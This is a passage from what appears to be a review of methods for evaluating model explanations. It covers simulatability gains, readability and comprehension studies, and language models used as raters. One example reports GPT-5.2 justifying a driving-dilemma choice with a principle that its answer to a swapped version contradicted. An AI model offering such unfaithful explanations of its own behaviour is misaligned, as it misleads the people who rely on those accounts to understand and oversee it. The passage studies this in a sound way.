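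Much of the difference between people and models comes from the scoring. People had to guess every time, but the model raters could decline, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong prediction. With explanations, the model raters declined much less often, which raised their scores. When GPT-4.1 guessed GPT-4's answers, it was right about 84% of the time without an explanation and 87% with one. Based on the study's tables, if both model raters had tossed a coin whenever they declined, their average gains would have been about 0.15 and 0.08, half the reported figures.

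The model raters are also poor substitutes for these participants. Their yes-or-no predictions matched people's about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Hong and Roth also measured anchoring, the tendency to predict that the model will repeat its original answer. With explanations of GPT-4's answers, GPT-4.1 predicted a repeat 2 to 10 percentage points less often, depending on how the question was changed. Where GPT-4's original answer was wrong and a language model had written the changed question, the drop was 20 to 30 points. Hong and Roth count this as an improvement, but a model that was wrong once may well be wrong again. A rater that abandons the original answer because it is wrong may be solving the problem instead of predicting the model's answer.

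### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a much larger test with 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Six datasets are tables of real or realistic records, such as those of patients, employees and bank customers, which the team turned into short descriptions. A model might have to say whether a patient has heart disease. The changed question describes another record from the same table that differs in at most two features, which avoids impossible combinations such as an executive on an entry-level salary. The seventh dataset contains dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit.

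Five language models, four of them also among the 18, predicted the answers with and without the explanations. The measure is

NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

where NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. A predictor that is right 95% of the time without explanations can gain at most 5 points, while one that is right 60% of the time can gain 40. Dividing by the room for improvement gives the share of the predictor's errors that the explanations remove, after subtracting any new errors. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, so NSG is 9.55 / 27.5, or 34.7%.

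| Model explained | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain in points | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% |

All 18 models had a positive gain, and the table includes the lowest and highest gains. Larger models scored better within the Qwen family, but there was no clear trend among the commercial models.

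Because of the division, a small change produces a large score when the predictor is already nearly perfect. A rise from 98% to 99%, for example, gives an NSG of 50%. The score also still depends on the predictor, so scores from studies with different predictors are not comparable. Gemini 3 Flash, the best predictor without explanations, improved from 79.4% to 84.2% with them, an NSG of about 23%. Qwen 3 32B, the worst, improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of 34%.

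The averages also hide failures. NSG was 42.8% on diabetes records but only 6.0% on the driving dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions worse (−30.4%). In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women. It explained that it was following "the principle of not taking active measures". When the team swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 contradicted that explanation by swerving into the men.

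Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the changed question wrong after reading it. This happened with 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model. The definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right before reading the explanation, so some of these explanations may have been unhelpful but not harmful.

Some prediction errors are unavoidable because a model may give different answers to the same question. The team asked two models the changed questions repeatedly and calculated the best score that any predictor could reach. For Qwen 3 32B, the best possible NSG was 77.8%, and its explanations achieved 35.6%. Most of the remaining errors were therefore avoidable in principle.

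### Explanations borrowed from other models

A positive gain doesn't prove that an explanation contains information specific to the model that wrote it, because any sensible account of which symptoms point to heart disease might help a predictor. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

The borrowed explanations worked nearly as well as the models' own. For the GPT-5 models, NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones, the largest difference among the five model families. For the Gemma models, it was 35.0% and 33.2%. Across the families, borrowed explanations kept 88% to 95% of the gain.

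The advantage of a model's own explanations was statistically clear in every family, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the advantage is small, roughly one extra correct prediction in a hundred if predictors are right about 72% of the time without explanations. Most of the benefit of explanations comes from information that another model could also have supplied.

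Hong and Roth found something similar in a second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026). Models answered questions about short passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. Llama 3's chains of thought raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 24.0 points when it predicted Llama 3's answers, and still raised it by 18.2 points on average when it predicted other models' answers.

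In this study, chains of thought improved predictions by 18 to 24 points, while explanations written after the answer improved them by 3 to 4. The first study had found almost no difference between the two. Mayne and colleagues found that Qwen models' chains of thought were less useful than the explanations the models wrote for users. The choice of changed question probably accounts for much of this. When two questions concern the same passage, reasoning about one can reveal the answer to the other. In one example, the model wrote in its chain of thought that the passage did not mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the changed question asked when that office was founded. The predictor had guessed a date, but after reading the chain of thought it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

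### Simulators that solve the task themselves

Poché and colleagues examined ConSim, an automated test that some of them had published in 2025. A language model, called the simulator, receives 20 texts with the labels that a classifier gave them, and sometimes explanations of how the classifier works. It then predicts the classifier's labels for 20 new texts. The test uses equal numbers of texts that the classifier got right and wrong, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score about 0.5.

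Simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets when they had only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. A simulator that matches all the classifier's correct labels must also match 40% of its errors to score 0.7. Poché and colleagues suspect that the simulators mostly labelled the texts themselves and often made the same mistakes as the classifier.

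The clearest case was a set of film reviews, where simulators without explanations gave the correct label more than 90% of the time but matched the classifier only about half the time. They were judging the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's labels. Explicitly telling the simulators to copy the classifier, even when they disagreed with it, generally lowered scores across the datasets.

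Explanations did little to help the simulators predict the model. Lists of words associated with each class typically added one to three points, and free-text rationales did not reliably help any of the four simulators. The content of the word lists hardly seemed to matter. For biographies of dentists, one method listed "Dentistry" and "teeth" as signs of the class, while another listed only academic words such as "Professor" as signs against it. Both methods averaged 0.712 on the group of medical professions that included dentists.

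Hiding the class names replaces one problem with another, because an explanation can then score well just by revealing them. Poché and colleagues tested a control that only reveals the names. With the names hidden, it scored 0.138 higher than no explanation and 0.022 higher than the best genuine method. With the names visible, it raised the score by only 0.002.

Besides including this control, Poché and colleagues make four recommendations:

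- Include extra cases in which the explained model is wrong, since correct answers reveal little about that particular model.
- Use several simulators, prefer more capable ones, and report their results separately.
- Repeat the test with enough random samples, and report the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that simulators can't easily solve from what they already know.

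They tested simulators that had up to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and did not reason step by step, so stronger simulators may make better use of explanations. But stronger predictors gained less from explanations in both Hong and Roth's first study and the study by Mayne and colleagues.

### How much of the positive evidence survives

The criticism is most damaging to scores with no comparison, such as the precision of about 80% on StrategyQA. A gain is safer because it subtracts what the predictor could do without the explanation. Solving the task is also a poor way to predict the model's answers on the datasets in Mayne and colleagues' study. The Qwen models averaged between 49% and 62% accuracy on the six datasets that have correct answers, so a predictor that always chose the correct answer would often have mispredicted the model's. The finding that explanations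 help language models predict answers about similar records therefore holds up fairly well.

The contribution of the explanations is less certain. Without them, the predictors in that study expected too many changes. When a model had kept its original answer, they wrongly predicted a change in 17–39% of cases. With explanations, the range fell to 12–20%. Some of the gain may come from an explanation making the original answer look more settled. Giving predictors an explanation that only restates that answer would test this. In Hong and Roth's first study, explanations instead made raters less likely to predict that the model would repeat its answer, so how explanations help may depend on the raters and questions.

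The results may not extend to less orderly settings. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in replies to real users' prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B described a piece of code as producing numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. It made such mistakes in 26 of 30 replies, but in one of 30 after the team renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The team then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which edits of this kind would change a model's behaviour.

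The team gave the predictor three tools that help describe a model's internal activity in words, and none improved its predictions. The descriptions nearly always mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour in question. But when the team checked one tool's output for edits that mattered, only 0.6% of cases included an explicit statement that one caused the other. These descriptions are not a model's own account of its answer, so the result doesn't contradict the positive findings. It does show that a text can mention the right feature and behaviour without stating the connection a reader needs.

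Karvonen and colleagues also point to a method for training models to give more faithful reasoning. It gained 35 points on questions where researchers had planted a hint, but only 2 points on more general questions.

Nearly all this evidence comes from questions with a few fixed answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) describes the difficulty with longer outputs. If a model's explanation is that a news summary should include the key event, a reader can predict that a summary of an article about the 2024 Olympic opening ceremony will mention the ceremony, but not how it will be worded. So a researcher has to score predictions about the content.

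### Is a readable explanation a predictive one?

Readers' approval of an explanation is a poor guide to whether it helps them predict the model. Chen and colleagues had people rate explanations for plausibility, meaning factual correctness and logical coherence. These ratings barely correlated with precision (0.012). Noise in the ratings can't fully explain the low correlation, because different raters' scores correlated at 0.388.

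An explanation can be clear and coherent but still mislead a reader about the model's other answers. In one of their examples, GPT-4 said that it would be hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people seldom eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said that pork belly would not be hard to find.

Hong and Roth's second study provides the closest test of fluency. One kind of explanation used a fixed template to quote the sentence that had most influenced the model's answer, and it raised prediction accuracy by 10 to 17 points. When a language model rewrote the selected evidence as a smoother sentence, the gain was only about 2 points. The rewriting may have removed useful detail, so this doesn't prove that fluency itself does harm, but the smoother wording clearly didn't make up for whatever was lost.

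Presentation may still affect how useful an explanation is. The explanations that Qwen models wrote for users helped predictors more than the models' chains of thought did, and were shorter, averaging 135 words rather than 722. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the extra length may hide the relevant information, but the shorter texts were also written in response to a direct request to name the important features. None of these studies varied reading difficulty while keeping the content the same, so they can't show how much readability contributes.

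## Whether an explanation suits its reader and is understood

How readable or informative a text is depends on what the reader already knows, so no single score holds for every reader. A lay adult learns something from the plain answer about the sky, but a physicist does not. Researchers can allow for this by asking whether an explanation suits a particular kind of reader, or by testing what readers understood.

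### Three explanations for three levels of schooling

*ELI-Why* studied whether GPT-4 can suit its explanations to a reader's schooling. GPT-4 answered each "why" question for an adult with an elementary-school education, for a layperson who had finished high school and for someone with a PhD in the subject. The prompts ruled out greetings and ornamental words, because GPT-4 tended to add phrases such as "playing in the park" to answers for the elementary-school reader, which changed the style but not the content.

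One human study covered 1,200 explanations written by GPT-4, three for each of 400 questions. Participants took the role of an educator and judged which level each explanation suited, without knowing the intended level. By majority vote, about 50% of the explanations matched their intended level, compared with 33% for random guessing. The researchers also collected explanations from the web for 40 questions, and 79% of these matched their intended level.

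That comparison probably makes the collected explanations look better than they are. The researchers took the elementary ones from an internet forum for simple explanations, the high-school ones from blogs and similar pages, and the graduate ones from research papers. Participants could often tell a forum post from a research paper by its tone, whereas GPT-4 wrote all its explanations in much the same style.

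Participants placed most of GPT-4's explanations at high-school level. They rated an elementary explanation of blood types one level higher than intended because it mentioned molecules and antigens. They also rated a high-school explanation of why the brain is folded higher than intended because it used the terms "sulci and gyri". They rated a graduate explanation of sweating lower than intended, although it mentioned homeostasis, partly because a participant found the topic simple.

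The question itself also seemed to affect how advanced an explanation appeared. When participants judged a high-school or graduate explanation to be elementary, its question tended to resemble those on the forum for simple explanations. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 had learned to answer such questions simply. Participants may also have found the questions childish, whatever the answer said.

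### Different scores in the same grade band

GPT-4's three kinds of explanation had different average scores on reading-level formulas, but the differences mostly disappeared when the researchers converted the scores to school grades. One of the formulas, Linsear Write, counts a long word as three short ones and divides the total by the number of sentences.

| Formula | Elementary | High school | Graduate |
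|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch Reading Ease | 53.8 (grades 10–12) | 45.5 (college) | 34.7 (college) |
| Linsear Write | 11.7 (grade 11 to college) | 12.2 (grade 11 to college) | 13.2 (grade 11 to college) |
| Dale-Chall | 9.3 (college) | 9.8 (college) | 10.6 (university graduate) |

*ELI-Why* calls this "interpretation collapse". It happens because the bands are wide. The "college" band on Flesch Reading Ease runs from 30 to 50, so a score can drop 11 points and stay within it. The scores did move in the right direction, and the differences were statistically significant.

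Individual scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation in Flesch Reading Ease of about 14 points at each level, more than the gap between neighbouring levels. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen elementary explanation would score as harder than a randomly chosen high-school one about a third of the time. The average elementary explanation scored at grades 10 to 12, which is a more serious problem for readers because the study defines elementary schooling as ending around grade 4.

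Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, varied the readability of its explanations more than GPT-4 did, from 60.9 for elementary readers to 34.6 for graduates. A small version of DeepSeek R1 hardly adjusted its explanations, with averages of 34.4, 34.6 and 31.0.

### Asking learners what was new to them

In the other human study, participants judged explanations for themselves. The researchers counted an explanation as informative only if it introduced a concept the participant didn't know and connected it to something the participant did. They tested this with a branching procedure.

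1. The participant reads an explanation written for a randomly chosen level.
2. The participant says whether it introduces a new concept. If it doesn't, the program shows the explanation for the next level up.
3. If it does, the participant says whether the explanation connects the concept to something familiar. If so, the explanation counts as informative. If not, the program shows the explanation for the next level down.

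Suppose a reader with high-school physics asks why the sky is blue. An explanation about air scattering sunlight may contain nothing new to them, so the program moves up to a more advanced level. An explanation that depends on an undefined "solar zenith angle" is new but doesn't connect to anything the reader knows, so the program moves down to a simpler level. If even the graduate-level explanation contains nothing new to the reader, the question counts as having no informative explanation.

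The study used 40 questions and four groups: people with elementary schooling, people with a high-school education, physics graduates and psychology graduates. Five people from each group answered each question, giving 200 responses per group. The researchers used only GPT-4 explanations that participants in the other study had judged to be at the intended level, a choice that should have helped GPT-4.

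GPT-4's explanations were often informative for people with elementary schooling. They gave the high-school group new information about as often, but suited that group's level less well. Results were worse for graduates, especially in physics. For physics graduates, GPT-4's explanations were both informative and written for their level in only 19% of cases (38 of 200 responses). The collected explanations did better in every group and were 20% more informative on average, a relative difference like the one between 50% and 60%.

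The figure for physics graduates is low partly because some questions were as basic as why we have day and night, which a physicist already knows. But the collected explanations did better on the same questions, so GPT-4's explanations also contributed to the low figure.

The procedure also gives no credit for improving a reader's grasp of a familiar idea. One high-school participant wrote that the graduate explanation of day and night "helped refine my understanding", but the explanation counted as uninformative because no concept in it was completely new. The researchers took participants' word that they had connected a new concept to something familiar, and did not test whether they had understood it.

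### Newer models

The study used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, which was already old when the paper came out in 2025. In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on summaries of medical research for American adults without medical training. They estimated each reader's preferred reading level by applying four readability formulas to health websites the reader had recently used. They also recorded what extra information each reader wanted. The models then wrote summaries with and without a profile of the reader.

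| Model | Distance from reader's level, in grades: no profile → profile | Requested information supplied: no profile → profile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.4 → 2.7 | 23% → 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0 → 3.6 | 33% → 55% |
| MedGemma 27B | 3.5 → 2.3 | 24% → 38% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.8 → 2.0 | 34% → 38% |

GPT-5.2 was the best at supplying what readers wanted to know, but it still missed nearly half of it and was worse than the older GPT-4o at matching their reading level. The reading-level result matters less, because a health website that someone has visited may be harder to read than they would like, and readability formulas have their usual faults. When GPT-5.2 was given a reader profile, the share of its added explanatory claims found to be supported in a check against medical literature fell from 64% to 51%.

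### When simple text suits some readers and not others

In *Know Your Audience*, August, Lo and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments, with 199, 191 and 203 people, to test how readers' familiarity with a topic changes their response to simple text. Cachola and colleagues used the ratings from these experiments to test reading-level formulas. Each person read summaries of three scientific papers, one at each of three levels of complexity. The most complex summaries consisted of sentences from the papers. An expert writer wrote the simpler versions for one experiment, GPT-3 for another and GPT-3.5 for the last, with instructions to explain details instead of removing them.

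People who had never heard of the topic found the simplest version easier to read than the paper's own sentences, while people who knew the topic well rated all the versions about the same. The table shows how the simplest versions differed and gives their advantage in reading ease on a five-point scale.

| Writer of the simplest version | Average length | Details kept | Advantage for newcomers |
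|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 359 words | 48% | 1.49 points |
| GPT-3 | 259 words | 42% | 1.64 points |
| GPT-3.5, told to keep details | 1,005 words | 98% | 0.36 points |

The paper's own sentences averaged 483 words. When the simplest version kept nearly all the details, it became twice as long and lost most of its advantage. Newcomers may therefore have found reading easier largely because there was less to read. The experiments can't separate the effects of length, content and wording, because all three changed together.

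Each summary had five sections that readers had to click to open. With the expert's summaries, readers who knew the topic fairly well skipped 0.68 more sections of the simplest version than of the most complex one. With GPT-3's summaries, the most knowledgeable readers skipped 0.90 more. August and colleagues warn that such readers may miss a study's limitations. People skipped the limitations section more often than any other.

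The evidence for this warning is weak. Only 26 of the 597 responses to the expert's summaries came from people who rated their familiarity at 4 out of 5, and none came from people who rated it at 5. The limitations made up 25% of skipped sections, compared with the 20% expected if people skipped all five equally often. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, the only clear difference was that moderately familiar readers skipped more of the medium version than of either other version. The finding about newcomers is much better supported, since it appeared in all three experiments. But the experiments measured how well people felt they understood, not their actual understanding.

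### Comprehension questions

A comprehension test consists of questions that a reader should be able to answer after reading. Readers of every version must get the same questions, but the choice of questions can favour one version. If a summary leaves out side effects, for example, the omission will lower its score only if the test includes a question about them.

*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google study that randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original texts, versions simplified by Gemini 1.5 Flash, or both. The 31 texts covered medicine, biology, law, finance, literature, philosophy, aerospace and computing. Researchers wrote two five-option questions on each text before seeing the simplified version. They excluded people with an education in the text's subject, who might answer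 from memory.

With the text still in view, people answered 44.3% of questions correctly after reading the original and 48.2% after reading the simplified version. The 95% confidence interval for the gain of 3.9 points runs from 1.6 to 6.3. Some correct answers were lucky guesses. If everyone who doesn't know an answer picks one of the five options at random, the share of answers that people really know is

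known = (observed − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2),

which rises from about 30% to about 35%. Even with simplified text, then, readers may have known only about a third of the answers.

Most of the benefit came from biomedical articles, where accuracy rose by 14.6 points. The gains were 5.5 points in finance, 3.8 in aerospace and computing, and 3.5 in law. When people had to answer without looking back at the text, they did worse with both versions, but those who read the simplified one still scored about 4 points higher overall. This suggests that the simplified text did more than make answers easier to find.

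People also felt more confident with the simplified texts and found them easier. Confidence rose clearly in biology and in literature and philosophy, although Guidroz and colleagues don't list these among the subjects where accuracy improved. So readers can become more confident without understanding a text much better.

Simplifying medical reports also seems to help readers understand them. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, participants answered 82.2% of questions correctly after reading versions simplified by ChatGPT, compared with 62.2% for the originals. The gain was largest for hospital discharge and MRI reports, at about 27 percentage points each. For pathology reports, it was 10 points and could have been due to chance. *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, a randomised trial, also found that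 people understood a simplified report better than the radiologist's original.

### Against summaries that people wrote for lay readers

All these originals were hard texts, many written by specialists for specialists. A model has a harder task when its summary is compared with one that a person has already written in plain language. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, made that comparison with 150 Americans without medical training. They took 50 medical abstracts, each with a plain-language summary written by a person, and had a language model write six more summaries of each. They prompted it once each for simplicity, informativeness, coherence and faithfulness, once for all four, and once without specifying any quality.

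Three kinds of measure gave different results. The model's summaries scored as easier to read on reading-level formulas than the summaries people had written, though they were longer. Readers' ratings of simplicity, coherence and informativeness showed no clear difference, although the summaries the model wrote to be simple got the lowest ratings for simplicity. Readers answered more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the summaries people had written.

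Chan and colleagues got a different result with GPT-5.2. Fifty people each read three expert-written summaries from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. For three other abstracts, they asked a chatbot at least three questions, and GPT-5.2 then wrote a summary based on their conversation. Their average comprehension score was 9.03 with the expert-written summaries and 9.83 with the personalised ones, a difference of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39). Twenty-seven people scored higher with the personalised summaries and 13 scored lower.

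This suggests that a conversation followed by a tailored summary works better than a fixed summary alone, but it doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 writes clearer summaries than experts. The chat gave people extra time with the material and a chance to ask about anything they didn't understand. Practice may also have helped, because the expert-written summaries always came first, although scores didn't rise steadily within either half of the study.

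### Do ratings predict understanding?

In Chan and colleagues' study, people also rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine qualities they were asked about, including simplicity, coherence and informativeness. But people who gave higher ratings did not score better on the questions. The correlations were all between −0.08 and 0.08, though with only 50 people, a true correlation of about 0.3 could still produce such a result.

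Guo and colleagues did find a link between ratings and comprehension in the 459 responses that passed their strictest quality checks. When a rating was one standard deviation higher, the comprehension score was on average 0.037 to 0.048 higher, or about four to five percentage points if the score runs from 0 to 1. The link was weakest for simplicity and strongest for how faithful the summary seemed, but the five ratings differed too little to rank them. Together, the studies suggest that ratings contain some information about understanding, but too little to replace a comprehension test.

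Automatic measures did no better. Of the ten that Guo and colleagues tested, only QAEval, which checks whether a program can answer questions from the text, clearly predicted readers' comprehension. Two coherence scores came close. LENS scores had almost no relation to comprehension, although LENS had detected shuffled sentences well in the earlier tests on damaged summaries.

Many studies nevertheless rely on ratings. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, a review of 38 studies with 387 lay evaluators, used ratings and readability scores as its main outcomes. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from other scientific fields preferred the model's simplified summaries for "understanding" in 73 of 92 judgments. These readers may well have understood the simplified summaries better, but their preference doesn't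 establish that they did.

### Filling in missing words

In a cloze test, the researcher deletes words from a text, traditionally every fifth word, and the reader fills them in. In the plain explanation of the sky, a reader might see "gas ____ knock some of it off course" and have to supply "molecules". A reader who understands the text should find this easier than one who doesn't.

Cloze tests are easy to make and need no written questions, but readers can fill many blanks from the nearby words or from what they already know. A physicist could complete the sentence about gas molecules without learning anything from the explanation. Shuffling the sentences would make the explanation harder to follow but leave many of the blanks just as easy to fill.

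*Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series*, the market-report study from July 2026, tests readability with a language model instead of a human reader. In its "smart cloze" test, a program labels each word's part of speech and deletes only content words, such as nouns, adjectives and words for direction. The model then chooses between the original word and wrong options of the same part of speech, so it can't find the answer from grammar alone. Its accuracy is the score for "domain-specific readability".

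GPT-4o-mini's reports scored 45.2% when the model had no extra help. News summaries raised the score to 47.3%, and sample reports by analysts raised it to 51.3%. The samples showed the model how analysts usually write, which probably made its wording more conventional and the missing words easier to guess.

The score therefore measures how predictable the wording is to a model that has already learned a great deal about finance. A report full of stock phrases could score very well, while a report with an unexpected finding could score lower because of the words that state the finding. Scoring explanations of why the sky is blue would raise the same problem. A language model could easily fill the blank in "blue is its ____", although the circular answer explains nothing, and it could also complete much of the technical answer, which a lay reader can't follow.

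The eye-tracking study of news articles found some connection between predictable wording and easy reading. But reading smoothly is different from understanding, and the July 2026 study doesn't compare its scores with people's answers to the same blanks, which would be a simple way to validate the test.

### Recall and reading time

In a recall test, readers write down what they remember of a text. In a teach-back test, they explain it in their own words, as if to someone else. The researcher can divide the text into separate ideas and count how many appear in the answer. The plain explanation of the sky has about four: sunlight is a mix of colours, gas molecules scatter it, they scatter blue more than red, and scattered blue light arrives from every part of the sky. A reader who mentions three of them scores 75%.

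Readers can get a high recall score by memorising phrases, and a text with few ideas is easy to remember in full. Teach-back makes copying harder but takes more effort from readers and scorers. Guo and colleagues found slightly better recall for some of the model's summaries, but the difference could have been due to chance. Guidroz and colleagues dropped free-text answers after a pilot study because many were too short to assess. People on paid survey sites may want to finish quickly. In another pilot, readers given long texts seemed to just search them for the answers, so the team shortened the texts.

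Reading time is even harder to interpret. Summaries averaged about 400 words in August and colleagues' experiment with the expert writer and about 790 in their experiment with GPT-3.5 (calculated from their figures), but people spent similar times on each summary, 143 and 137 seconds respectively. People probably skimmed the longer summaries, so the similar times don't mean that the texts were equally demanding. The record of which sections people opened helps because it shows some of what they skipped.

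Some published reading times are estimated rather than measured. *ELI-Why* allowed 14.69 milliseconds for each character, so its reading times are simply text length in other units. Of the seven automatic measures it compared with participants' judgments of school level, this one had the strongest association.

### What plain-language specialists check

People who write for readers with particular needs have their own ways of judging a text. In *Beyond Readability Metrics*, Kumar, Glazko and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 practitioners at three American disability organisations who turn laws, policies and research into plain language for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities. The researchers also ran 28 automatic measures on 33 documents from four organisations, comparing each original with its plain-language version.

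The organisations' versions had an average Flesch-Kincaid grade of 10.2, down from 14.7 for the originals but still above the targets in published guidelines, which range from grade 3 to grade 8. Only ten of the 33 documents reached grade 8 or below, and only one reached grade 6. The documents did much better on vocabulary. At every organisation, common words made up an average of 94% to 98% of the text, above the target of 92%. Practitioners still described the documents as successful and reported good feedback from their communities.

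To find out what the practitioners look for, the researchers asked five of them to think aloud while reviewing GPT-4o's simplified versions of 12 documents.

| Concern | Documents affected | What practitioners check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing definitions | 92% | Whether the text explains terms that its readers won't know |
| Accuracy | 42% | Whether the meaning is still the same, especially in law |
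| Structure | 33% | Whether headings and lists follow the layout that readers are used to |
| Lost information | 25% | Whether the text still includes every item and condition |

Practitioners found 54 technical terms that needed explaining, and GPT-4o had defined none of them. Deciding which terms need a definition takes experience with the readers, because a short, common word can have a special legal meaning. Adding a definition also lengthens a text and can worsen its grade, as it did for the summary about lung disease.

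Accuracy and completeness can conflict with brevity. GPT-4o reduced a legal description of a killing to "covers serious crimes like kidnapping, robbery, and more", which no longer described the same offence. One practitioner also objected to "and more", because readers should get the full list with each item defined. Such omissions would raise the score on a measure that favours shorter text. Layout also depends on the audience. One organisation uses flat lists without headings for its summaries of laws, while a practitioner at another wanted bold headings.

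İlgen and Hattab (2025), in *Toward Human-Centered Readability Evaluation*, propose a score for health information that combines automatic measures with people's feedback on clarity, trustworthiness, tone, cultural relevance and whether readers can act on the text. They also set out a protocol for validating the score.

Kumar and colleagues did not test any of the documents on the people they were written for, although one of the 11 practitioners has an intellectual or developmental disability. The average grade of 10.2 could mean that the formula misses what makes these documents understandable, or that the documents are still too hard and their writers haven't noticed. Asking the intended readers comprehension questions about both the organisations' versions and versions rewritten to meet the targets would help to decide between the two.

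## Language models as raters of explanations

A researcher can have a language model score explanations by answering the same questions as human raters. This requires no reference text or list of possible answers, and it costs much less than a panel of readers. On plain-language summaries, model raters matched readers' ratings better than most reading-level formulas did. But model raters have faults, which vary with the model, the prompt and the texts.

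### How a prompt becomes a score

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) describes an early design with the usual parts. The prompt for coherence starts with the task, which is to rate one summary of a news article on one quality. It then gives a scale from 1 to 5 and a definition, under which a coherent summary should "build from sentence to sentence to a coherent body of information". From these, the model writes its own evaluation steps, such as checking that the main points appear in a clear order. The researchers add these steps to the prompt, followed by the article, the summary and a form with a blank for the score.

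The simplest way to read off the score is to take the number the model writes in the blank. But models nearly always write whole numbers, and often the same one, so many texts tie. Liu and colleagues instead weight each possible score by the probability that the model gives it:

score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + … + p(5) × 5.

Here are some invented probabilities for the coherence of two of the sky explanations.

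| Explanation | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Contradictory | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.5 |

The most likely score is 4 for both explanations, but their weighted scores differ. GPT-4's probabilities were not available, so Liu and colleagues asked it for each rating 20 times and averaged the answers. In this example, an average of 20 answers for the plain explanation has a standard error of about 0.13, which is too large to reliably distinguish two texts whose scores differ by only a tenth of a point.

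They tested the design on SummEval, a collection of news summaries that people had rated for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency with the article.

| Version | Average Spearman correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, full design | 0.514 |
| GPT-4, without probability weighting | 0.502 |
| GPT-4, without evaluation steps | 0.500 |
| GPT-4, bare request for a score | 0.479 |
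| GPT-3.5, full design | 0.401 |

The choice of model mattered much more than the details of the prompt. The full design improved on a bare request by only 0.035, while using GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 worsened the result by 0.113.

G-EVAL uses the same steps for every text and requests only a score, so the model writes no reasoning about the particular summary. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) added such reasoning with GPT-3.5 on the same collection. The average Pearson correlation with people's ratings was 0.40 when the model gave only a score, 0.45 when it gave a score and then a reason, and 0.52 when it analysed the summary before scoring it.

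Adding rated examples to the prompt helped less reliably. When the model gave only a score, five examples raised the correlation from 0.40 to 0.46. When it wrote an analysis before scoring, one example lowered the correlation from 0.52 to 0.37, and five lowered it to 0.49. GPT-3.5 had written the analyses in those examples, and it tended to comment on qualities other than the one being rated.

### When one fault lowers every score

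Hu and colleagues' study mainly examined that tendency. They took 1,000 good texts, such as summaries and paraphrases, and damaged each in 18 ways. They designed each kind of damage to harm one quality, and any broader quality that includes it, without affecting the others. Language models then scored the original and damaged texts from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities. Hu and colleagues wrote five definitions of each quality, ranging from little more than its name to a description of every score level.

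The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average scores fell for some kinds of damage, using a detailed definition.

| Damage | Intended target | Fluency | Coherence | Simplicity | Informativeness | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspell words | Grammar | 3.27 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| Contradict facts in the source | Non-contradiction | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.54 | 2.52 | 3.68 |
| Use uncommon phrases | Simplicity | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
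| Swap sentences | Coherence | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Delete a sentence | Informativeness | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

Damage meant to harm one quality often changed the scores for others. The three kinds of grammatical damage lowered all seven scores that they should not have affected, by 0.44 to 1.74 points. Contradicting the source lowered the fluency score almost as much as misspelling did, although it should not make a summary less fluent. Yet swapping or removing sentences barely changed GPT-3.5's scores, even for the quality these changes were meant to harm.

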